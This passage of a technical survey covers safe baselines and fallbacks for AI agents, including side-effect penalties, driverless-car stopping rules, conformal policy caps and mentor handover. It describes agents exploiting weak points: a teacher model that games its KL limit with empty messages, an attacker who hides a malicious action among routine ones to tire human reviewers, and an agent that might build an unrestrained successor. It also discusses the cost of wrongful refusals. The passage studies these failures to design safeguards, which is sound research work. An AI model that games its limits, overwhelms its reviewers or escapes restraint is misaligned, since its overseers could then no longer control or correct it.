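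In the version by Krakovna and colleagues, the rescue earns 50 points and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step on which the world differs from the inaction state. If it rescues the vase at step 2 and then leaves it alone, the world differs for 18 steps and the agent finishes with 32 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks three steps after the rescue, the world differs for only three steps and the agent finishes with 47.

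Stepwise inaction removes both incentives. The agent is penalised for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and after that the baseline includes the intact vase. The pallet would arrive even if the agent did nothing at this step, so its arrival adds no penalty.

### Results in the grid worlds

Turner and colleagues' full method uses stepwise inaction as its baseline, penalises gains as well as losses, and simulates several steps ahead. They changed one design choice at a time and tested each version in five worlds, where the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put the vase back or block the pallet.

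| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Starting state as reference | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction as reference | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No simulator | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
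| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests. It had no incentive to put the vase back or block the pallet, so the penalties caused the penalised agents' failures on these tests.

Relative reachability, the method in the last row, comes from Krakovna and colleagues. It scores every state from 0 to 1 by how easily the agent can reach it, and penalises the average reduction in these scores compared with the reference. Suppose a world has ten states, all fully reachable from the reference. If an action makes three of them unreachable and leaves the rest unchanged, its penalty is 0.3. An older measure depends only on how easily the agent can return to the reference itself, so it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

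Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability with inaction as the baseline and a penalty on losses only. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their own design choices. Krakovna and colleagues provide some support for this, as relative reachability with stepwise inaction performed well in their crate, vase and sushi worlds. So did a version of attainable utility preservation. The older measure failed the crate test with all three baselines, because the agent had to move the crate irreversibly to reach its goal and incurred the maximum penalty wherever it pushed the crate.

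One version of relative reachability also passed the vase test with inaction as the baseline. It penalised the agent only for making states unreachable, regardless of how long they would take to reach. The agent could always put the vase back, so rescuing it incurred no penalty and the agent had no reason to undo the rescue.

With the starting state as the baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the off-switch, while Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone. The penalty weight may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 and report that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 in each world and kept the one that scored best for safe and useful behaviour, which a designer can do only if they already know which behaviour is right.

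### A default is not necessarily safe

Stepwise inaction has its own flaw, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent incurs a penalty for this predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leaves the door open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and closing the door counts as a deviation.

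The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This baseline brings back the incentive to undo a rescue. One proposed remedy is to reward the agent in every state where its task is complete, so that it loses the reward if it puts the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks are never complete, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

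A more basic difficulty is that this kind of baseline was never meant to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues say it represents "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action". If something bad would have happened anyway, the agent didn't cause it, so it isn't a side effect. That is a reasonable way to assign blame. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also compares actions with a default, but it uses that default as the fallback too, so the default has to be harmless.

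Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing, which may be harmless for a cleaning robot, would probably cause a crash if the agent were driving a car on a motorway. Measuring from the moment the agent started doesn't help if it took over from a human driver while the car was moving. They suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider choosing a safe baseline an open problem for tasks that need continuous control.

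Using a crash as the baseline also distorts the penalty. Suppose doing nothing would leave the car with a total of 1 on its auxiliary goals, and steering would leave it with 20. In the single-step version of attainable utility preservation, the scaled penalty for steering is (20 − 1)/1 = 19. At a weight of 0.67, this subtracts about 12.7 points from the agent's reward, while reaching the goal in most of the grid worlds earned 1. The penalty can also be too small. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road where doing nothing always leads to a crash, the agent wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

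Simulating several steps ahead introduces another error if the simulated agent takes one action and then does nothing. As Lindner and colleagues put it, the agent can jump but can't plan its landing. A lane change has the same problem, because it is safe only if the car straightens out afterwards.

### Where a driverless car should stop

Engineers call a driverless car's fallback the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the car reaches when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The right place to stop depends on the situation. The British standards body BSI gives two examples in its definition, *Minimal risk condition*. A car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop at once.

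Stanford CIS (2022), a research centre for law and technology, discusses whether stopping in a live traffic lane can count as a minimal risk condition. Under SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, the answer can depend on what has failed, including the driving system itself. If a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check its path to the shoulder, stopping in its lane may be the best it can do. But if the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can still reach, every system always reaches it, and the requirement rules nothing out.

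The proposed solution is to distinguish the attainable condition, which is the best the driving system can manage in its present state, from the expected condition, which is what a working system could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. After the deer strike, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed even though it did its best. Defining loss by the attainable condition automatically gives the designer a harmless baseline, but passengers and other drivers would care about the expected condition.

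A crash in San Francisco shows how hard it is to choose between stopping and pulling over as the default. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged the pedestrian with it. The Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023) reports that the pedestrian was dragged about 20 feet and critically injured.

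Cruise's software already had a fallback that depended on the state. After a collision, it chose between pulling over and staying put, based on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It misread this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Cruise's update would have kept the car where it was. Even a rule with the right default for every state can still cause harm, because the car applies it to its estimate of the state, which may be wrong.

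Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a month would have one every ten months to about eight years, on average. Neither ordinary testing nor a controller that learns from losses is likely to reveal such a flaw in time.

Waymo robotaxis blocked traffic by staying put during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). A comment by Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing the streets could therefore require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility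 of hundreds of cars freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo changed its fallback during the outage. It told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was also updating its cars to give them more information about regional power cuts. In terms of the decision rule, the company added the outage to the state s, so the baseline could depend on it.

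The California DMV's new rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cover part of the same problem. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and that local officials can keep driverless cars out of certain areas during emergencies.

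### Standard care

Doing nothing is often a poor default in medicine, because an untreated patient may get worse. Standard care, the treatment doctors would normally give, is a more natural baseline, and its harm is known, though not zero.

Suppose standard care causes a serious complication in 2% of patients. The controller can then meet a 5% target in the long run. But if the penalty weight rises until everyone gets standard care, the controller will miss a 1% target, even when a safer treatment is available.

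The designer could instead count only harm beyond what standard care would have caused, which gives standard care zero loss by definition. But nobody can observe this loss for an individual patient, who receives only one of the treatments. It can also make a better treatment look harmful. Suppose standard care causes complications in 2% of patients and a new treatment causes them in 1%, independently of who would have had them under standard care. Then 0.98% of patients (0.01 × 0.98) have a complication under the new treatment that they would have avoided under standard care. Another 1.98% (0.02 × 0.99) avoid a complication they would have had under standard care, but the loss can't go below zero, so it doesn't include this benefit. The new treatment therefore has an average loss of 0.0098, compared with zero for standard care, even though it halves the number of complications.

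### Refusal and silence

For a language model, the usual fallback is to refuse. If the loss counts only harmful text, a refusal always has zero loss. But a refusal could harm someone who asks whether they have taken a dangerous dose of a medicine. Silence can be worse, because after a refusal the person at least knows to look for help elsewhere. If an agent that monitors a server stays silent when it is unsure, its operators can't tell whether it is unsure or has found no problems.

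The evidence from 2025 and 2026 only partly shows how much harm wrong refusals do. The tests by Bonagiri and colleagues and in *AgentAbstain* scored whether the agent behaved correctly, but neither tracked what happened to people after a wrong refusal. Even small losses could matter. If an agent refused every task in *AgentAbstain*, half of its refusals would be wrong. If each wrong refusal had a loss of 0.1 and each correct one had none, the average loss would be 0.05, so refusals alone would use up a 5% target.

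### Asking a person

Deferring to a person looks safer than refusing, since someone with better judgement can still approve a useful action. It is also common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown that the first system required about a third more review.

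People may also disagree about what is dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, labelled each action as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Because the models were told to differ in outlook, these results are weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

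Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. A program sends the riskier-looking actions to the reviewer and approves the rest automatically. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews ℓ reaches a capacity C. After that, the chance of catching one is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02(ℓ − C))

so it falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are reviewed |
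|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. As Turan acknowledges, this follows from the assumed fatigue. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions reviews nearly half of them at the lowest level of attention. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, the formula alone would make the reviewer miss about half of them. Turan didn't measure fatigue in real people, so a designer can't use the simulation to work out how many reviews are too many. It does show that, if attention falls this quickly, asking about harmless actions makes the reviewer miss dangerous ones.

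An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious program sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. Fifty harmless actions therefore produced 44 reviews, well above the capacity of 25, and the malicious action got through about 40% of the time. When a program sent only 26% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time, which was also its highest success rate against the cautious program.

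Reviewer fatigue is a problem for the penalised rule because it makes the baseline's loss depend on how often the agent defers. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are harmful. A fresh reviewer catches them all, so deferring has zero loss. A tired reviewer who catches only 20% of them approves the other 80%, for an average loss of 0.08. If the target is 0.05, the controller raises the penalty weight, which makes the agent defer at least as often and gives the reviewer no chance to recover.

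The designer could make the fallback depend on workload, so that the agent asks the reviewer when they have capacity and otherwise holds the action back. This keeps an exhausted reviewer from approving harmful actions, but it works only if waiting is safe, and the backlog at Waymo shows that it may not be.

### The least harmful option available

Sometimes every option does some harm. In the text games, Overman and Bayati defined loss as only the violations beyond the minimum available, so as not to penalise the agent for harm it couldn't avoid.

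Zero loss then means only that the agent did no avoidable harm at that step. Total violations are the unavoidable minimum plus the excess, and the controller limits only the excess. If the least harmful options average 0.5 violations per step and the excess averages 0.05, the agent averages 0.55 violations per step while meeting a 5% target.

The agent's own choices can also raise the minimum. Suppose a character in a game can join a gang of robbers without committing any violation, but after joining, every option in the next nine scenes involves at least two violations. An agent that joins and always takes the least harmful option commits at least 18 violations, yet its total loss is zero. If it had refused to join, it might have committed none. Stepwise inaction has the same weakness in the door example, because it treats the results of earlier actions as part of the default.

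Comparing the agent's results with the best it could have achieved from the beginning would fix this. But the designer would have to predict the outcomes of choices the agent never made. That may be possible in a short game, but it is much harder for an agent that works in a company for months.

### Four baselines at a 10% target

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati test how much the choice of baseline matters by repeating their coding experiment with four ways of choosing the baseline patch. They set a target rate of 10% and ran each method three times, on 300 issues each time.

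| Baseline | Harmful patches chosen |
|---|---|
| Low-effort patch | 10.4% |
| Patch with the lowest deviation penalty | 11.1% |
| Patch whose lowest rating from any overseer is highest | 9.8% |
| Patch with the highest average rating | 10.7% |

All four rates are within 1.1 percentage points of the target, or about three patches out of 300. Overman and Bayati conclude that their method doesn't need an oracle to specify the baseline.

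That conclusion is too strong. The published results for this test give only the harm rate at a single target. They omit the number of issues solved, so one baseline could have made the agent much less useful than another. They also omit each baseline's own harm rate. The low-effort patch never contained a planted security hole, but under the other three rules the baseline could have been a high-effort patch that did. A baseline that was harmful 5% of the time could have produced the same figures, because the controller can hold the long-run average at 10%.

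Letting the overseers choose the baseline also removes a protection against mistakes they all make. Suppose the bold patch in the worked example has a security hole, but all four overseers miss it and rate the patch 0.9. With the minimal patch as a fixed baseline, the bold patch has a deviation penalty of 0.2 and a utility gain of 0.7, so a weight of 3.5 excludes it. But both rating-based rules would make the bold patch the baseline, since its lowest and average ratings are now the highest on the list. It then has zero penalty and the highest utility score, so the agent chooses it at every weight.

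The rule that picks the patch with the lowest deviation penalty is circular as stated, because whichever patch the designer names as the baseline has a penalty of zero and so satisfies the rule. The designer has to fix some other reference first. If that reference is the low-effort patch, the rule selects it again, unless another patch has exactly the same ratings.

Another way to avoid the circularity is to choose the patch with the smallest total distance from all the others. With the original ratings in the worked example, these totals are 2.5 for the minimal patch, 2.0 for the mild one and 3.5 for the bold one, so the mild patch would become the baseline. This rule selects the most typical patch, which may not be the safest. If an agent proposed two nearly identical harmful patches and one sound patch that looked very different, the rule would choose a harmful one.

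## Learning a baseline, and training a model to use one

A designer who can't write down a safe default may already have a usable baseline in operation, such as a website's current layout or a language model's previous version. Such a reference policy comes with records of its performance, which the designer can use to decide where a new policy should depart from it.

### Copying the old policy where data are thin

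Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, consider an agent that must learn from a fixed set of records of an old policy's actions, without trying any actions itself. An ordinary learning method estimates from the records how well each action works, then picks the action with the best estimate. The estimates are unreliable for actions the old policy rarely took, because an action that worked both times it was tried may have done so by luck.

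The method sets a minimum number of observations. If the records contain fewer observations of an action in a given state, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the best estimate among those with enough data.

Suppose a customer-service agent chose between four replies with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the records contain 48, 33, 17 and 2 examples of them respectively. If the minimum is 10 examples, the fourth reply keeps its 5% even if both of its examples went perfectly. The best of the other three gets the remaining 95%.

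Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's expected total reward is at least the old policy's minus some slack. Raising the minimum number of observations reduces the slack, but it can still be far too large to be useful. In one of their test worlds, a grid of 25 squares, no policy can earn more than 1. With a minimum of 20 observations and 95% confidence, their formula gives a slack of more than 100.

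The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of records for the grid and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning beat the old policy on average but quite often produced a disastrous policy, even when the sets were large. With a minimum of 20, the new method was safe even in the worst 1%.

Copying also preserves the old policy's rare mistakes. If the fourth reply is harmful, customers will keep getting it 5% of the time. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that can lower the probability of a poorly observed action but never raise it. This variant has no proven guarantee, but it was usually safer and more successful.

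Both versions require the old policy's probabilities, but often the records show only the actions taken. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the safety bounds to old policies that must be estimated from such records.

### A budget for experiments

An agent that learns while acting has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they are better. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the option it picked. The agent may try unfamiliar options as long as its total reward never falls below a fixed share of what the default would have earned.

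Their example is a fictional company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. Suppose its default page earns 100 a day, so its total revenue must always average at least 90 a day. Each day on the default page then adds 10 to a budget for experiments. A new page might earn nothing, which would use up 90, so the company has to run the default page for nine days before the first trial. Once it is confident that the new page earns at least 80 a day, it needs to budget only 10 for a trial and can test the page every other day. Once it is confident that the page earns at least 90, trials use none of the budget.

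Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm keeps the total expected reward above the limit at every step. It collects less reward than an algorithm with no limit, but the difference grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the permitted loss from 10% to 5% doubles this difference. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives rather than to expected reward. This suits areas such as health care and investment, where people may not tolerate doing worse than the default even by chance.

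Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, report that many companies use a simpler method, giving the existing policy 95% of the traffic and choosing at random for the rest. This is safe in the same sense, but it can leave part of the allowance unused. Suppose the existing policy uses three options with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the company insists on at least 80% of its reward, whatever the options turn out to be worth. Random mixing can raise the probability of the rarest option only to 0.205. Zhu and Kveton add the spare probability to the rarest options first, which gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, so the company learns more about the least familiar option at the same level of safety.

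### Matching the past is not zero loss

These methods guard against losing reward, which may have little to do with harm. Suppose a sales agent's old policy misleads 2% of customers, and a new policy misleads 6% but sells twice as much. If reward measures sales, the new policy easily satisfies both guarantees.

The designer could define the reward as 1 minus the loss. The old policy then earns 0.98 per customer on average. A rule that permits a 10% drop in reward requires only 0.882, so the agent may mislead up to 11.8% of customers. If the rule permits no drop, the agent may still mislead up to 2%, as the old policy did. The rule therefore guarantees zero loss only if the old policy had zero loss and no drop is permitted.

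### Capping a new policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, a paper at ICML 2026, let the user set a target rate α for the loss itself. They start with a reference policy π0 that already meets the target and a new policy π optimised for reward. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at β times the reference policy's:

min(π(a), βπ0(a))

They then rescale the results to add up to 1. A smaller β means more caution, as does a larger penalty weight λ.

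Suppose the reference policy takes a cautious action with probability 0.99 and a risky one with probability 0.01, while the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.

| β | Cautious action, capped | Risky action, capped | Probability of risky action after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
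| 80 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.800 |

For any β up to about 0.202, the cap applies to both actions, and rescaling gives back the reference policy exactly. A KL penalty with a finite weight does this only if the actions have equal utility scores. Rescaling can also raise the final probability above the cap. At β = 1, the agent takes the risky action almost five times as often as the reference policy does.

### Choosing the cap from old records

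The method uses the reference policy's records to estimate how much harm the capped policy would do. If the capped policy takes an action twice as often as the reference policy did, each record of that action counts twice. The method starts from the smallest β and raises it as long as the estimated loss stays within the target.

Suppose the example above has 1,000 records, of which ten are of the risky action, which did harm every time, and the other 990 are harmless. The target is 5%. At β = 1, each harmful record counts 4.76 times and each harmless one 0.96 times, which gives an estimated loss of 4.8%. The method then adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight, because the next case could be worse than anything in the records. This raises the estimate to 5.2%, which is above the target, so the method uses a lower β of about 0.96. The agent then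 takes the risky action 4.6% of the time.

Prinster and colleagues prove that, when losses run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × instability

The instability is the average proportion by which the chosen β changes when one record is replaced by another. If it is 2% and the target is 5%, the bound is 6.9%. The choice can be unstable when few of the records are harmful. In the example, replacing a harmless record with an eleventh harmful one would lower β from 0.96 to 0.88.

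The proof assumes that the reference policy's average loss is at most α and that the mix of situations the agent meets stays the same. The designer has to know the probabilities of both policies, and each policy must give some probability to every action that the other might take. A baseline that puts all its probability on one action fails this last condition, because the cap on every other action would be β times zero and the agent could never take any of them. The guarantee is an average over all situations, so the agent may do much more harm in some than in others.

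A cap chosen from old records works from the first decision, unlike the online controller, which has to see harm before it reacts.

In the experiments, the method chose training data for three prediction tasks, with a 20% cap on picking records that broke a rule. It stayed within the cap and still improved the predictions. In another test, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols, a simplified version of designing biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its designs were soon infeasible. With targets above 60%, the capped model found slightly better designs than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

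An infeasible design in that test only wasted a trial, but a 60% target would be useless for an agent that could do real harm. The exact weights also take too much computation, so the test used approximations, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

### Staying close to an imitator

If the reference policy is a person, nobody can look up the probabilities of their actions, so a designer can train a model to imitate the person and then keep the agent close to the imitator with a KL penalty or limit. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to a good imitator and still do things the person never would.

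Suppose a person would never delete a company's logs. The imitator is trained on a limited number of the person's decisions, which aren't enough to rule out deletion, so it gives deletion a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is then only about 0.001, which suggests an excellent imitator. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it but an infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does. An agent that deletes the logs every time has a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9, from the imitator, so a limit of 10 would allow it.

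Cohen and colleagues argue that more data hardly helps with this problem. Their argument uses an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the person's behaviour so far, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some new event, such as the first time the date reads 2027, and reward-maximising behaviour from then on.

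No data from before the event can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the second needs 30 more bits of program, its weight stays at least 2⁻³⁰ times that of the first. Once the event happens, the agent can therefore maximise its reward for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 in the units used above. This bound holds however safely the person behaved. As data accumulates, the simplest events stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows extremely slowly.

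One experiment tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral, which played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral before this training served as the imitator. With a KL limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to send empty messages, because the student then also sent empty replies, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few empty messages used up much of the KL limit. Later ones used very little, since the imitator by then assigned a high probability to more of them.

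A second group of agents, with a limit of 10, learned the same habit with moderate success. That limit allows behaviour that the imitator shows in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps ignoring the student in even one real conversation in 22,000. The experiment shows an agent exploiting an option that its imitator merely didn't rule out, although silence isn't a catastrophe and the result doesn't confirm the whole theory.

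A pessimistic imitator keeps all the hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the logs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leave the logs | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Delete the logs | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.70, so the imitator has a 0.30 probability of asking a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. An agent within any finite limit can't delete the logs, because the imitator gives that action zero probability.

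The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently for a large language model, even approximately. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing them may help, though they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

### Handing over to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives the agent its own incentive to avoid unfamiliar behaviour. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards from familiar behaviour, a new scheme could improve them only slightly and, according to its model, might lead to a reward as low as −L.

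At each step, the agent calculates the average future reward it expects from its best plan, counting later rewards slightly less. If the result is −1 or lower, a trusted mentor chooses the action. Suppose a plan has a probability p of leading to a reward of −L for ever, and otherwise earns the maximum of 1. Its value is

1 − (L + 1)p

which is −1 or lower when p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over. Raising L makes the agent more cautious, much as raising the penalty weight does.

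The mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI policy, also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from it. If there are several mentors, the agent picks one at random each time.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a theorem about capability and another about safety. The first is that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The mentors' share of the steps falls towards zero, but this can take a very long time. With the theorem's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, each mentor's stint around the millionth step lasts 230 steps, and the next begins about 100 steps after it ends, on average. Mentors are therefore still acting on about 70% of steps at that point, and their share falls to 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

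The safety theorem covers any event that a short computer program can recognise from the history of the agent's actions and observations. If L is large enough, the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes the event unless a mentor has caused it first. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the program's length, so an event whose program is 20 bits longer needs an L about a million times larger. After a mentor has caused the event once, a larger L is needed to stop the agent from repeating it.

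The mentors must have a safe action available whenever the agent hands over control, though they don't have to recognise every catastrophe or know in advance which of the agent's plans are dangerous. Having a safe action available is harder than behaving safely on their own, because a mentor inherits whatever the agent and the other mentors have already done. For example, a mentor that takes over when a company's records are half moved must be able to finish the move or undo it. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as a question for further study.

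The paper also acknowledges that the agent can't be computed, and it reports no experiments. The agent treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may avoid achieving things that no mentor could. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Rewards for falling back

Language models are trained partly by trial and error, so a developer could reward them for taking a fallback. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value c between 0 and 1 for a fallback. They first tried this on a small neural network in a maze. Reaching the goal was a success, walking to a safe square near the start was a fallback, and hitting a wall or running out of time was an error.

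| Fallback reward c | Result of standard training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | the agent stopped using the fallback |
| 0.2 | it reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving |
| 0.3 or more | it always used the fallback |

The agent's chance of success explains this pattern. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p on average, so falling back gives a higher average reward when c is greater than p. At the start of training, the agent succeeded about 20% of the time, so an attempt was worth more than the fallback at c = 0.1 but less at c = 0.3. At c = 0.3, more practice might have raised the success rate well above 30%, but the agent stopped making attempts before it could improve.

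Once the agent had started falling back almost every time, it couldn't easily recover. Standard training adjusts an agent according to differences between the outcomes it produces, and an agent that falls back 99.9% of the time produces almost no other outcomes. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks to zero as the probability of any one outcome approaches 100%.

Their solution is to maximise a different quantity:

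(1 − c) ln(success rate) + c ln(1 − error rate)

The logarithm makes rare successes count for much more. Suppose c is 0.4 and an agent raises its success rate from 1% to 2% by falling back less often. Its average reward rises by only 0.006, but the new quantity rises by 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42. The agent therefore still has an incentive to succeed even when it nearly always falls back.

In practice, the agent has to succeed occasionally for this to work. With a success rate of 1%, the chance of seeing at least one success is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. In the maze with c = 0.8, agents that trained on 16 or 32 attempts at a time still ended up always falling back, but those that trained on 64 did not.

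The new quantity also changes which policy is best. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem succeed with probability p < c, and the model can't tell which attempts will fail. Average reward is highest if the model never attempts the problem, but the new quantity is highest if it makes an attempt with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). The model then answers wrongly with probability 1 − c, which is 20% of the time at c = 0.8. In real training, the model can end up attempting hopeless problems less often than this formula gives, because if no attempt in a batch succeeds, only the pressure to avoid errors remains.

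Arora and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as the fallback. A sentence at the end of each problem specified how cautious the model should be. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, a model with 4 billion parameters gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model could have been right on at most 20.9% of problems at the boldest setting, so at most about two-thirds of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting were right.

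In Minesweeper, a fallback meant reaching the end of the game without hitting a mine or finishing the board. Rewarding fallbacks even improved success.

| Training method | Fallback reward c | Boards completed | Mines hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method's variant with no fallback reward | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| New method | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| New method | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| New method | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
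| Standard training | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Without a reward for falling back, the model hit mines much more often towards the end of a game, when only a risky guess could still earn a reward. The same incentive could lead a coding agent to ship a doubtful patch just before its deadline.

These models learned a habit of falling back, with no guarantee that they will do so in any particular state. c is not a target error rate, so a user who wants at most 5% errors has to find a suitable c by testing. The fallbacks in the tests were harmless by design. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, and they note that a suitable fallback can be hard to specify and may differ greatly between fields.

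### What a clean record can certify

Whether a baseline comes from an old policy, a person or a trained model, someone has to check that it is harmless. Suppose it causes harm with probability p each time, independently. The chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3.

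| Harmless trials in a row | Highest harm rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

A record of 59 trials without harm supports a 5% target for the harm rate, but ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million harmless trials. No finite record can establish the zero loss that Overman and Bayati's theorem assumes. One harmful case in n trials raises the upper limit on the harm rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n. If reviewers catch only 70% of harmful cases, a record with no detected harm gives a limit of about 4.3/n.

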